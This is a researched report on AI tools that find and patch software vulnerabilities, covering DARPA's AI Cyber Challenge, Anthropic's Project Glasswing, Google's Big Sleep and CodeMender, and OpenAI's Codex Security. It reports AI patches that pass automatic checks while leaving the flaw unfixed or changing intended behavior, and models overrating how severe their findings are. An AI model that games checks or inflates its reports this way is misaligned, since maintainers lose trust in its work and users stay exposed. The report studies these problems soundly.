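*SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examined how hard the contest's tasks were. The researchers include members of several finalist teams and of a company that helped run the contest, so they had unusual access but also a stake in the result. In their test under ideal conditions, ordinary fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws. Two simple AI agents, each given an input that triggered the flaw, correctly patched 31 and 33. The competing systems still found 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed, often because a language model could work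 out what kind of file or message the program expected.

The totals overstate how reliable the patching was. Among patches that passed every automatic check, human reviewers judged 38% of one simple agent's and 46% of the other's to be wrong. Some of these stopped the crash without repairing its cause, and one distorted the colors at the edges of images. Among the finalists, 84% of the patches from the winning system, Team Atlanta's Atlantis, were correct, compared with 32% and 23% for two others. A maintainer who trusts the automatic checks could therefore announce a fix that leaves users exposed.

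Some backdoors in the contest were obviously labeled and only needed to be deleted. But neither the finalists nor the simple agents produced a valid patch for a disguised backdoor in Apache POI, a library for reading Office documents.

DARPA's most quoted figure is a cost of $152 per task, which it misleadingly compared with bug bounties of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. A "task" could be a demonstration of a flaw, a patch, a verdict on someone else's report, or a bundle linking these together (DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*). The seven teams spent $359,000 on computing and AI models, which at $152 each implies about 2,360 successful tasks. If every team had found and patched every planted flaw once, the total would have been only 882, so the tasks must include a lot of repetition. One team produced over 1,200 demonstrations of a single flaw before its system crashed.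 Dividing the $359,000 by the 43 planted flaws that at least one team patched gives about $8,300 per flaw.

Even $8,300 is only a rough guide. It leaves out the prizes and two years of development, but it includes seven teams doing the same work, and the teams also used the money to find some real flaws. DARPA initially reported 18. Zhang and colleagues counted 25, and Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, says engineers eventually reproduced 27 issues. Some of the 27 were not security problems under the projects' own rules, and projects had already fixed others before the engineers checked.

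The finalists released their systems as open-source software, but few outsiders could run them. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that all seven were "largely unusable outside their original teams" more than six months later. The winner's system needed more than 20 rented machines in a cloud environment that closed after the contest. Chin and colleagues, some of whom helped build it, adapted it to run on ordinary computers and found ten new bugs, three of them severe, in eight projects. They later adapted parts of every finalist's system in the same way, and in April 2026 the software moved to OpenSSF (Diecks, 2026, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*).

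The tools have since produced real fixes, mostly when run by the teams that built them. Woeste, who works for the nonprofit that coordinated the contest's disclosures, reports that the FuzzingBrain team found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, of which maintainers confirmed 43 and patched 36. Team Atlanta found 25 in 16 projects, with nine fixed so far. But DARPA wanted maintainers to use the tools themselves, and it set aside another $1.4 million to help teams integrate them into important software. Cost may remain an obstacle for volunteers, since running a single system can cost over $1,000 an hour in AI model fees if nobody sets a limit.

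### The AI labs' cash and credits

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave the finalists $350,000 in credits for their models, or $1.05 million in total. Each team could spend up to $50,000 on models during the final itself. The seven teams spent $82,000 of their combined $350,000 limit, or 23%. They may have used other credits while building their systems, but the final shows that teams can use much less than they are offered.

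Since then, the labs have promised much larger sums. In March 2026 Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Google, Google DeepMind, GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI together committed $12.5 million in grants, which Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF would manage (OpenSSF (2026)). That is at least twice what Alpha-Omega gave out in 2024, but if it were spread evenly over the roughly 1,000 projects in OSS-Fuzz, each would get about $12,500, which wouldn't pay one developer for long.

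When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing the next month, it pledged up to $100 million in credits for Mythos Preview and $4 million in donations to open-source security organizations. Some of the $4 million was for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, so adding it to the $12.5 million could count the same money twice. OpenAI began its cybersecurity grant program in 2023 with $1 million in credits, cash or the equivalent. In February 2026 it pledged another $10 million, all in credits.

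A million dollars in credits is worth a million dollars only to someone who would otherwise have bought that much use of the model at list price. The credits probably cost the lab less than that to provide. They suit a security team that has people to check the results but no money for computing. Most maintainers are short of time, so $4 million in cash could help them more than $100 million in credits. Because the offer is for "up to" $100 million, the final amount depends on how much the recipients use.

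The labs have begun to pay for some of the work of handling security reports. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a partnership with Alpha-Omega to help maintainers process and triage reports, and acknowledged that some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. To the extent that Anthropic's own reports created that work, the partnership should count as a cost of its search program rather than an additional contribution. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, welcomed the $12.5 million but said that funding alone would not solve the problems that AI tools are causing maintainers.

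### A bounty of last resort

A more ambitious way around the free-rider problem is to make everyone pay. *The Case for a Bug Bounty Program of Last Resort* (Frei and Rochford, 2021) proposed that a government or an industry association buy flaws in any important software, including open-source projects and the products of small companies that can't afford a bounty. The buyer would pay $50,000 to $250,000 per flaw, depending on severity, and pass each one to the developers to fix.

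They estimated that buying 81% of the medium, high and critical flaws published in 2020 would have cost $1.73 billion. If cybercrime costs the world $1 trillion a year, as they assumed, preventing 0.17% of those losses would cover the program's cost, though they set a more cautious target of 0.5%. Estimates of the losses range from $100 billion to $6 trillion. At the low end, the program would have to prevent about 1.7% of losses to cover its cost.

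Those percentages may be too low, because Frei and Rochford assume that the buyer would face roughly as many flaws as in 2020. Curl's bounty paid an average of about $1,200 per flaw, while the buyer would offer at least $50,000 for even a medium-severity one. That would give people with AI models a strong reason to search every obscure program they could find, adding to 2026's surge in published flaws. Frei and Rochford also note that bounties can tempt dishonest developers to plant flaws and collect the reward. This danger is greater when the reward exceeds many volunteers' annual income.

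The larger problem is that the $1.73 billion pays for finding flaws, and by 2026 people were finding flaws faster than they were being repaired. That is why the much smaller Internet Bug Bounty stopped taking reports. In 2021 it was reasonable to think that too few people were searching. Frei and Rochford also recognized that small suppliers may lack the resources to repair what others report, and they would have rewarded people who build defensive tools as well. A bounty of last resort would now have to spend much of its budget on maintainers, and it still could not make a hospital install the patch.

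## What has Anthropic's Project Glasswing delivered?

By November 2, 2026, open-source maintainers had fixed 629 of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them under Project Glasswing. As far as Anthropic knew, nobody had fixed the other 4,458. Companies that use Anthropic's models to search their own software may have fixed far more, but outsiders can see very little of that work.

### From restricted access to open enrollment

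Anthropic launched Glasswing on April 7, 2026, to give defenders a head start. It thought its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at finding and exploiting flaws to release to everyone, and it expected other companies to have similar models soon. So it limited access to about 50 partners whose software much of the internet depends on, and they began searching their own code. In May, Anthropic reported that it had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Outside security firms check some of those results, and maintainers write most of the fixes.

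Anthropic gradually gave more people access. In August, Claude Security, its code-scanning product for business customers, began using a newer model, Mythos 5. Customers saw the findings but could not use the model directly, according to SecurityWeek. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with a program for verified security professionals and created three tiers of access (Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

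That month Anthropic also opened OSS Scanner, which sends findings straight to open-source projects that sign up. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company did this because its models had produced more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months and people had reviewed only about 6,000 of them.

### What the dashboard counts

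Anthropic (2026) publishes its open-source results on a dashboard. The May figures below come from Anthropic's update that month, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (Help Net Security).

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
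| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after a check | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported without an independent check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 1,596 in 281 projects | 5,087 in 680 projects |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched upstream | 97 | 629 |

Candidates include every distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude finds. Six security firms hired by Anthropic try to reproduce candidates and judge how serious they are. "Reported" means that Anthropic has told the maintainers privately, and "acknowledged" means that they have replied. Anthropic also calls reported flaws "disclosed", but Coopersmith noted that this doesn't mean they are public. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts a flaw as patched upstream if a fix landed after the report. Maintainers don't always announce fixes, so Anthropic has to look for them with Claude and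 may miss some.

Between May and November, the share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched doubled from 6.1% to 12.4%, but the number still waiting nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic stopped reporting. The share of reports they had acknowledged also fell, from 91% to 71%.

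Some of the reports were too recent for anyone to have fixed them, so the 1,596 May reports better show how many get fixed over time. Even if all 629 patches had been for the May reports, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them after more than five months. The true share is lower, unless Anthropic later withdrew or merged many of those reports.

Maintainers seem to fix the serious flaws first. By May they had patched 75 of the 530 reported flaws that Anthropic classed as high or critical (14%), against 22 of the other 1,066 (2%). An overall rate of 12.4% therefore probably understates the share of serious flaws they have fixed.

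Anthropic also said in May that high and critical flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average must exclude the 86% that were still open, so the typical flaw takes longer. The 30-day deadline for high and critical flaws takes effect in January 2027. Less serious flaws will get 45 days, according to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). If maintainers patch no faster than in 2026, many serious flaws will become public before a fix exists.

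According to the table, the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 after a check. Some of the other 4,147 duplicated known bugs, and Anthropic may have sent some to maintainers before the firms checked them. Anthropic also says it hasn't had the capacity to report many confirmed bugs. In May, 827 confirmed high or critical flaws were waiting to be reported, more than the 530 it had reported. Reporting is therefore a bottleneck for Anthropic as well as checking, and maintainers can't fix confirmed flaws they don't know about.

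### 0.6% or 12.4%?

VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, considers these results a failure. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity, compares 37,966 findings with only 217 fixes. Garrity took the number of fixes from Anthropic's ledger, a public list with one coded entry for each flaw that Anthropic has reported or plans to report.

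| Calculation | Result | What it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 217 ÷ 37,966 | 0.6% | What share of candidates has led to a fix that the ledger shows? |
| 629 ÷ 37,966 | 1.7% | What share of candidates has led to any fix Anthropic knows of? |
| 629 ÷ 5,087 | 12.4% | What share of reported flaws have maintainers fixed so far? |

Anthropic publishes two different numbers of fixes, most likely because its ledger describes a flaw only when the flaw's disclosure window closes. Until then, a flaw that a maintainer has already fixed can apparently still be listed as "disclosed". The ledger had 4,866 entries with that label and 217 listed as fixed. Together they total 5,083, almost exactly the dashboard's total of reported flaws, so the 412 fixes missing from the ledger's count are probably among the 4,866.

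This also changes VulnCheck's most damaging comparison. Garrity counted nearly 12,000 new findings and just 15 new fixes between early September and November. But *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) put the dashboard's count of patched flaws at 421 in September, and by November that count had risen by 208. That is still slow, but it's about 14 times the rate in the ledger.

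VulnCheck's own data also suggest that 217 is too low. Garrity has found 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic, including some that the ledger doesn't list, and projects usually publish a CVE when they have a fix.

The 12.4% figure is the better measure of what happens to a report after a maintainer receives it. Dividing by all 37,966 candidates mostly measures how many Anthropic hasn't processed, and maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't been told about. But the critics have a point about the headline number, because reading "37,966 findings" as a measure of improved security overstates the known fixes by a factor of 60.

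Garrity also criticized a jump in duplicates, from two in September to more than 1,650 in November, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic held on to them. This seems to be a misreading, because Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. If a bug was already known, Anthropic marks the entry as withdrawn, and it had withdrawn 419 entries for that and other reasons. Garrity's September post offers better evidence of rediscovery, identifying 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

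The duplicates are still a problem, because maintainers had to deal with them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in October it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them. By November 2, after Anthropic had removed duplicates and withdrawn reports, the dashboard showed 3,225. So about one in three of the unchecked reports was probably a duplicate or later withdrawn. The 37,966 candidates may well contain thousands of duplicates too, or about 8,500 if duplicates are as common there as in the ledger.

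In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, published in June, the security expert Schneier (2026) called it "weird" that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws. He also objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without providing the details. The ledger and the glossary have since addressed part of that objection. Anthropic has good reason to hide the details of unpatched flaws, but it could publish a breakdown of the 4,147 confirmed findings without giving attackers anything to use.

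### Real bugs, disputed severity

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they checked. VulnCheck doubts this "true positive rate" because so many findings turned out to be duplicates, but Anthropic counts a duplicate as a true positive because the bug is real. Anthropic also counts "won't fix" cases, which are real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to repair, perhaps because attackers can't normally reach that part of the code. Anthropic says this is because the firms count before the maintainers have seen the report, and only the maintainers can say whether they will fix the bug.

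That is a reasonable way to check whether Claude invents bugs, but it is a much weaker guide to how many useful reports a maintainer will receive. Anthropic recommends the number of patches as a more reliable measure of impact.

The rate also can't be applied to the 31,590 candidates that the firms haven't checked, because Anthropic sends the firms the most serious-looking ones first. In May, Claude had rated about 92% of the checked findings as high or critical, but only 27% of all candidates. A model may well be more accurate about a flaw that lets it take over a machine, because it can demonstrate the takeover, than about a minor flaw whose importance depends on how people use the program.

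Claude tends to overrate severity. In May, Anthropic reported on 1,752 findings that Claude had rated high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all of them from the outside firms, judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real but only 1,094 (62.4%) to be high or critical. Maintainers have been stricter. Garrity compared the findings that both Claude and the maintainer had rated by September, and found that Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that highly. The maintainers' ratings mostly come from published advisories, so they probably leave out many reports that maintainers dismissed as trivial.

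Some of the flaws were serious. One in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, would have let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a website is genuine and, for example, make a fake bank site look legitimate. Another, in the FreeBSD operating system, could have let an attacker run code on a machine over the network without logging in. Both now have public CVE entries.

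### Two exploited flaws

Attackers are known to have exploited two of the 442 CVEs that Garrity attributes to Anthropic. One was in Ghost, a program for publishing websites, and let people read a site's database without logging in. Garrity presents the low number as evidence that the flaws Anthropic finds are of little use to attackers.

As with the flaws in the Chromium records, the low exploitation rate could equally mean that the fixes came in time. It may also be too early to tell, since VulnCheck has found that exploitation often starts months after publication. Two cases are too few for a reliable rate. The observed rate is 0.45%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05% to 1.6%.

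The dates of the attacks would help distinguish between these explanations. If attackers were using a flaw before its patch came out, they had found it independently, and reporting it ended their advantage sooner. If the attacks started afterward, attackers may have learned about the flaw from the patch, which is the harm Rescorla feared from publication. Comparing the 0.45% figure with the rate for equally severe flaws that other people found in similar software would show whether it is unusually low.

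Attackers can read public descriptions of hundreds of these flaws and are known to have used only two, which suggests that publishing the flaws has done little harm so far. But if most of them are of so little interest to attackers even with a public description, fixing them may not have prevented many attacks either.

### What maintainers made of the reports

Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down so they had time to design patches. Others wanted every finding at once, including unchecked ones, and OSS Scanner is for them.

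A project that joins gets a bundle of reports, each with an explanation, a way to reproduce the problem and sometimes a proposed patch. The findings are checked by AI agents, not people. Under the terms described in *OSS Scanner* (Cornelißen, 2026), maintainers are responsible for verifying every report and patch, and Anthropic limits its total liability to $1,000. A finding carries no deadline unless Anthropic later confirms it by hand.

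Cornelißen's main criticism is that the service helps those who need it least. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page says the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Cornelißen thinks PostgreSQL, OpenSSL and curl can do that, while a library that two people maintain in the evenings must wait until someone at Anthropic has time to check its findings. This description is fair, but sending unchecked reports to volunteers who are already behind would be worse. The arrangement could even help small projects if Anthropic's reviewers used the time it saves to check those projects' findings. The time that confirmed findings wait before Anthropic reports them would show whether this happens.

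To show that the unchecked reports are good, Anthropic had professional testers examine 97 findings from an early version of the scanner, covering 48 projects. They judged that 85 met the standard for a normal report, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was wrong (Pogorelec, 2026, in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*). Claude had rated all 97 findings high or critical, and the testers normally check Anthropic's reports on its behalf.

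Some maintainers agree with that verdict. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL told Anthropic that its reports, including the raw ones, were "as good and sometimes better than what we get from people". Arapov particularly liked reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can confirm them right away. Todd Ouska of wolfSSL said that all but two of 74 reports were valid and that five led to CVEs.

Curl's experience sounds much worse. Its maintainers enrolled in late October, and on November 5 an automated email announced 45 vulnerabilities. Four days later, VulnCheck reported that curl had rejected 19 of the 34 it had published, confirmed six as low severity and was still assessing nine. Stenberg has since given the final result for all 45 in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

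| Curl's verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug, no security risk | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong, with a patch that would have created a vulnerability | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) described real problems, but only five (11%) described vulnerabilities. The results at wolfSSL were similar, where 97% of reports were valid and 7% became CVEs. Ouska emphasized the high share of valid reports, while VulnCheck emphasized the low share of vulnerabilities. Stenberg mentioned both, calling the reports high-quality but saying they labeled bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily.

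Curl's results are also consistent with Anthropic's test, which covered only findings rated high or critical. The scanner had rated 44 of curl's 45 findings as low severity and one as medium. Curl had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Together, the results suggest that the scanner is reliable about serious flaws but poor at deciding which small bugs matter for security, a weakness that Anthropic's test could not have revealed.

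That weakness takes up maintainers' time. Curl's team spent days assessing the reports, which were long and repetitive. Some of the proposed patches were nearly right, but more often somebody had to work out the fix. When Stenberg wrote about it, 11 of the bugs were still open, and nobody had yet looked at another 23 ordinary bugs in the same bundle. He said it would be reasonable for curl to reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

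Most of the benefit to curl came from reports Anthropic made before curl enrolled. In May, a test with Mythos produced five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, which curl's team reduced to one. On September 15, an Anthropic researcher used the scanner to find the flaw that could let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. The team confirmed it within hours and moved its next release forward by two weeks. The flaw was only the third since 2021 that curl had rated high severity.

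Even that flaw would have been hard to exploit. The victim had to upload a file of about the right size to the attacker's server, and the attacker had to predict how the victim's machine arranged its memory. Stenberg expected most attempts to cause only a crash. Still, that one report probably did more for curl's users than the 45 in November, and it took far less work to assess. Curl would have kept most of the benefit if Anthropic had sent only findings of high or critical severity.

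Stenberg also thinks that someone else with an AI model would probably have reported the same 45 problems if curl had not joined. If so, curl learned little from the scanner that it would not have learned anyway. But attackers could find the same problems, which makes fixing the few real vulnerabilities more urgent.

### What the partners fixed

Firefox offers the best public evidence of what the partner half of Glasswing has delivered. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's May update. Firefox can update itself automatically, so these fixes had a good chance of reaching users in time.

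Mozilla had found less than a tenth as many flaws in Firefox 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The increase suggests a much better model, but Mozilla's staff may also have searched harder the second time, or had better tools and more practice. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that the ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but could not tell how much better Mythos was at finding them in practice.

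If older models could have found most of the same flaws, as Epoch's finding suggests, Anthropic's main contribution through Glasswing was to pay for the search and get people to act. That could still be worth a lot. Anthropic said that in the first three weeks of Claude Security, customers used Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November. Anthropic attributes this to customers fixing their own code, which suggests that code ownership can matter more than the choice of model.

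Most partners' results are much harder to assess. Anthropic said in May that its partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and that most had found hundreds each. Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic did not say how many flaws the partners had fixed in total. If the partners rated severity the way Claude does, a large share of the 10,000 may be less serious than their ratings suggest.

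Public records will miss many of these fixes. When Cloudflare repairs software on its own servers, its customers don't have to install anything, so there may never be a CVE. VulnCheck's count of 442 CVEs could therefore leave out much of Glasswing's most useful work. The dashboard covers only open-source software, and it may not include all of that. In August, for example, the Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* said the foundation's teams had scanned 230 code repositories with Mythos 5 in three days. They sent the findings to projects through the foundation's own channels, and the fixes were still under way.

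Some indirect signs suggest that partners are fixing many flaws. Anthropic reported that one release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before, but Anthropic chose which partners' successes to mention. Anthropic has also searched its own systems and says it fixed more than 18,000 security issues there (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026)), though an "issue" can be much less than a vulnerability.

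The May update describes only one real attack that the program helped to stop. A criminal broke into a bank customer's email account and made fake phone calls to get the bank to send $1.5 million. Mythos Preview helped the bank detect the fraud and block the transfer, which did not involve fixing any software.

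## What have OpenAI's and Google's AI security programs delivered?

Google and OpenAI also use AI to search other people's software, but both have built programs that write patches as well as report flaws. Open-source projects have accepted 472 patches from OpenAI's main program. Google's best evidence comes from a single flaw, which it says its AI found when attackers were about to use it.

### Big Sleep and the SQLite flaw

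Google DeepMind and Project Zero built Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches software for unknown flaws. It had found its first flaw in real software by November 2024, according to Google's *A summer of security*. It also searches Google's own code and has found flaws in Chrome.

In 2025, Google's threat analysts saw signs that somebody was preparing to exploit a software flaw, but the analysts could not identify it, Techzine reported. Big Sleep, Google's AI agent, found the flaw in SQLite, a small open-source database that runs inside many other programs. A malicious database command could make a number overflow, causing the program to read memory it should not. Years of fuzzing and human inspection had missed the flaw. Google Cloud said that only attackers had known about it and that they were about to use it. The company believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled such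 an attack.

If Google is right, this one fix is better evidence than a long list of flaws. The value of a fix depends on the chance that an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw, and here that chance was 100%. In the earlier illustration with slow patching, fixing a flaw with a 5.7% yearly chance of rediscovery did $0.24 million more harm than good. Fixing a flaw that an attacker already has would prevent the full $2 million of secret attacks and add no harm from publication, which would have happened anyway.

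Outsiders can confirm part of Google's account. The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use* gives the flaw's CVE number, CVE-2025-6965, and anyone can read SQLite's code. Google called the flaw critical, though its severity score of 7.2 out of 10 is normally classed as high. But Google is the only source for the claim that attackers knew about the flaw and were about to exploit it. Google may have good reason to hide how it watches attackers, but it could still say when its analysts saw the first signs, when Big Sleep found the flaw and when the fix came out.

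The analysts also deserve much of the credit because they knew there was a flaw to find. Human researchers with the same clues might also have found it, though perhaps too late. The attackers may have moved on to another flaw.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, used a different AI tool to find more than 100 verified, high-severity flaws in two days while investigating the theft of a company's source code, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities*. Fixing the flaws was more urgent than usual because the thieves could have searched the code for them too, though it is not known whether they did.

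### Chrome's 1,072 fixes

Google's largest published success is in its own browser. *Chrome stronger with every update* describes a system Google's engineers built in early 2026 that uses its Gemini model to search Chrome's code. SecurityWeek reported that versions 149 and 150 fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. That is an average of 536 per version, up from fewer than 47. One flaw the system found had let attackers escape Chrome's sandbox for 13 years.

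These fixes probably protected users sooner than most patches that AI labs send to open-source projects, because Chrome updates automatically. Judging by the number of bugs, Google's staff and bounty hunters seem to have missed a lot, though many of the bugs may be minor.

AI writes candidate fixes for most of Chrome's vulnerabilities. A second agent picks the best one, others write tests for it, and a developer reviews the result. AppSec Santa (2026) complained that Google had estimated the hours saved by automated triage but had not published how often a fix broke something or had to be reversed. The criticism is fair, since even a 2% failure rate among 1,072 fixes would mean about 21 bad ones.

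### CodeMender

CodeMender, Google DeepMind's code-repair agent, patches new flaws and can also rewrite existing code to remove a whole class of flaws. When Google DeepMind (2025) introduced it in October, it had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months.

Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz in July 2026. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) explains that when OSS-Fuzz makes a program crash, CodeMender receives the details, explores several possible causes at once and writes a patch. The system then checks that the patched program compiles, no longer crashes and still passes its tests. For now, a Google engineer also reviews each patch before a maintainer sees it. The service covers only memory flaws in C and C++ programs, and Google sends nothing to projects that restrict AI-written code.

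The combination makes sense because a crash proves that something is wrong, so maintainers get few false alarms. But Kilian and Ingram did not say how many patches CodeMender had offered or how many projects had accepted them.

### From Aardvark to Daybreak

OpenAI launched its security agent, then called Aardvark, to a small group of testers in October 2025. It looks for flaws, tries to confirm them and suggests fixes. It became Codex Security and opened to paying customers in March 2026, according to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*.

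By then, Codex Security had scanned 1.2 million commits, or saved changes to code, and reported 792 critical findings, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Launches Codex Security, Scanning 1.2 Million Code Commits* (2026). In June, SQ Magazine put the total at 30 million commits in more than 30,000 codebases. These figures mostly measure how much code the tool has scanned. Outsiders can, however, look up the 14 CVEs that it-daily credits to the testing period.

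OpenAI said in *Codex Security now in research preview* that it had cut the rate of false positives by more than half. The benefit depends on the original rate, since a fall from 80% to 40% would still leave customers checking many flaws that don't exist.

Codex Security is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's wider security program. Daybreak also gives verified defenders access to models that are more capable than the public versions and refuse fewer security tasks. In return, the defenders accept identity checks, limits on what they may test, and monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* described an earlier form of this scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber. In August, OpenAI extended access through security companies, whose customers can benefit without applying for access themselves (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026).

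OpenAI has also promised $1 billion in subsidized access over six months to local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks, nonprofits and maintainers. But the results on its *Daybreak* page all concern open-source projects, so they don't show what verified defenders have fixed in their own systems.

### Patch the Planet

The open-source results come from Patch the Planet, which OpenAI runs with the security firm Trail of Bits. An engineer from the firm asks each project's maintainers where help would be most useful, then spends a week on the project. Engineers check every finding by hand, remove duplicates, correct the severity ratings and often write the patch.

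The checking matters because models rate everything as critical unless told otherwise, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). The firm got far fewer false positives when a project had listed the attacks it tries to prevent. Maintainers could write that list once and benefit every time someone scans their code.

OpenAI's page and the undated live counter on Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* page give an earlier and a later count.

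| | Earlier count | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 41 | 72 |
| Issues found | 858 | 2,055 |
| Patches written | 263 | 679 |
| Patches accepted | 143 | 472 |
| Issues still without a patch | 595 | 1,376 |

The share of issues with an accepted patch rose from 17% to 23%. That is well above Anthropic's 12.4%, but an "issue" here need not be a vulnerability. Trail of Bits thought its best contributions in the first week might not have been bug fixes. At python.org, for example, it added automatic security checks to the process for changing the site's code. The number of issues without a patch more than doubled, even though OpenAI was paying people to write patches.

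Projects have accepted 70% of the patches written. The counter lists the other 207 as open and has no category for patches that maintainers rejected, so the 70% isn't a usual acceptance rate.

Outsiders can check the first week's work in detail, because Trail of Bits (2026) published a list of 64 proposed code changes, 37 of them accepted, and 51 public reports. Many other findings remain secret until somebody fixes them, and The National CIO Review's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Focus on Software Remediation* noted that this limits independent review. The maintainers quoted by Trail of Bits are enthusiastic, though the firm chose which comments to publish. One said the program found nine new vulnerabilities in four days, after an audit the year before and many AI scans by other people.

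While testing GPT-5.5 for safety, outside the Patch the Planet program, OpenAI staff found a flaw in Firefox. Mozilla patched it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that pays researchers to break into products. Five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox then withdrew, and nobody broke into the browser at the contest. OpenAI attributes the withdrawals to the patch.

If that is correct, several expert teams were relying on the same flaw, and rediscovery is far more common among people attacking a popular browser than the RAND figures suggest. However, Mozilla was fixing hundreds of other flaws that spring, and some of those fixes may have disrupted the teams' plans. The patch probably prevented little harm directly, since contestants hand over the flaws they find to be fixed. But this case, like the SQLite one, provides evidence about people who were ready to attack, which a count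 of flaws does not.

### Does a ready-made patch save time?

A proposed patch saves a maintainer time only if checking it takes less time than writing a fix. Suppose writing a fix takes six hours and checking a proposed patch takes two. If the patch is wrong, the maintainer has lost two hours and must still spend six. Patches then save time on average only if more than a third of them are correct. In general, the share of correct patches must exceed the checking time divided by the writing time.

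Recent tests suggest that AI can usually meet that standard for ordinary flaws, but that automatic checks overstate its performance. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports a manual review of 630 patches for the 63 flaws planted in DARPA's contest. Pogorelec's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes a Northwestern University study that checked AI patches for 112 real flaws against the tests maintainers had written for their own fixes. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) covers six flaws whose fixes involved several parts of a program.

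| Test | Passed the easier check | Counted as a proper fix |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta, best setup | about 89% | about 71% |
| Northwestern, newest model | about 90% | about 61% |
| 1Password, two models | 86% of 3,067 patches | 26% of 6,080 patches |

The easier check was roughly whether the patch stopped the known crash or attack. As in the earlier study of DARPA's contest, some patches passed without fixing the cause. In Team Atlanta's review, a more common problem was changing the program's intended behavior, which 55 of the 145 bad patches did. *PatchBench* (2026) tested 11 agents and found that checking only for the crash inflated their success rate 1.83 times.

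The 1Password result is the most disputed. Some of the prompts deliberately gave the models wrong information, but the success rate with correct information was still only 31%. *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (Wheeler, 2026) summarizes the reanalysis by Trail of Bits, OpenAI's partner, that produced the 86% figure. That figure measures only whether patches blocked the supplied attack, so it does not refute the 26%.

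There are better reasons to doubt the exact figure. The models that graded the patches agreed with human reviewers only 65.9% of the time, according to flyingpenguin's hostile but detailed *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026). They also missed most of the 248 patches that repeated a mistake in the Linux developers' first fix. That mistake shows that people write bad patches too, but 1Password's study had no proper human comparison. The earlier finding that about 7% of security fixes don't fully remove the flaw is a better basis for comparison, though those flaws may have been simpler.

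AI patches may be a poor choice for complex flaws, even if their true success rate is well above 26%. Wheeler quotes 1Password's researchers as saying that judging such a patch often takes as much understanding as writing a good one. If checking an AI patch takes as long as writing one, it saves no time even when it is correct.

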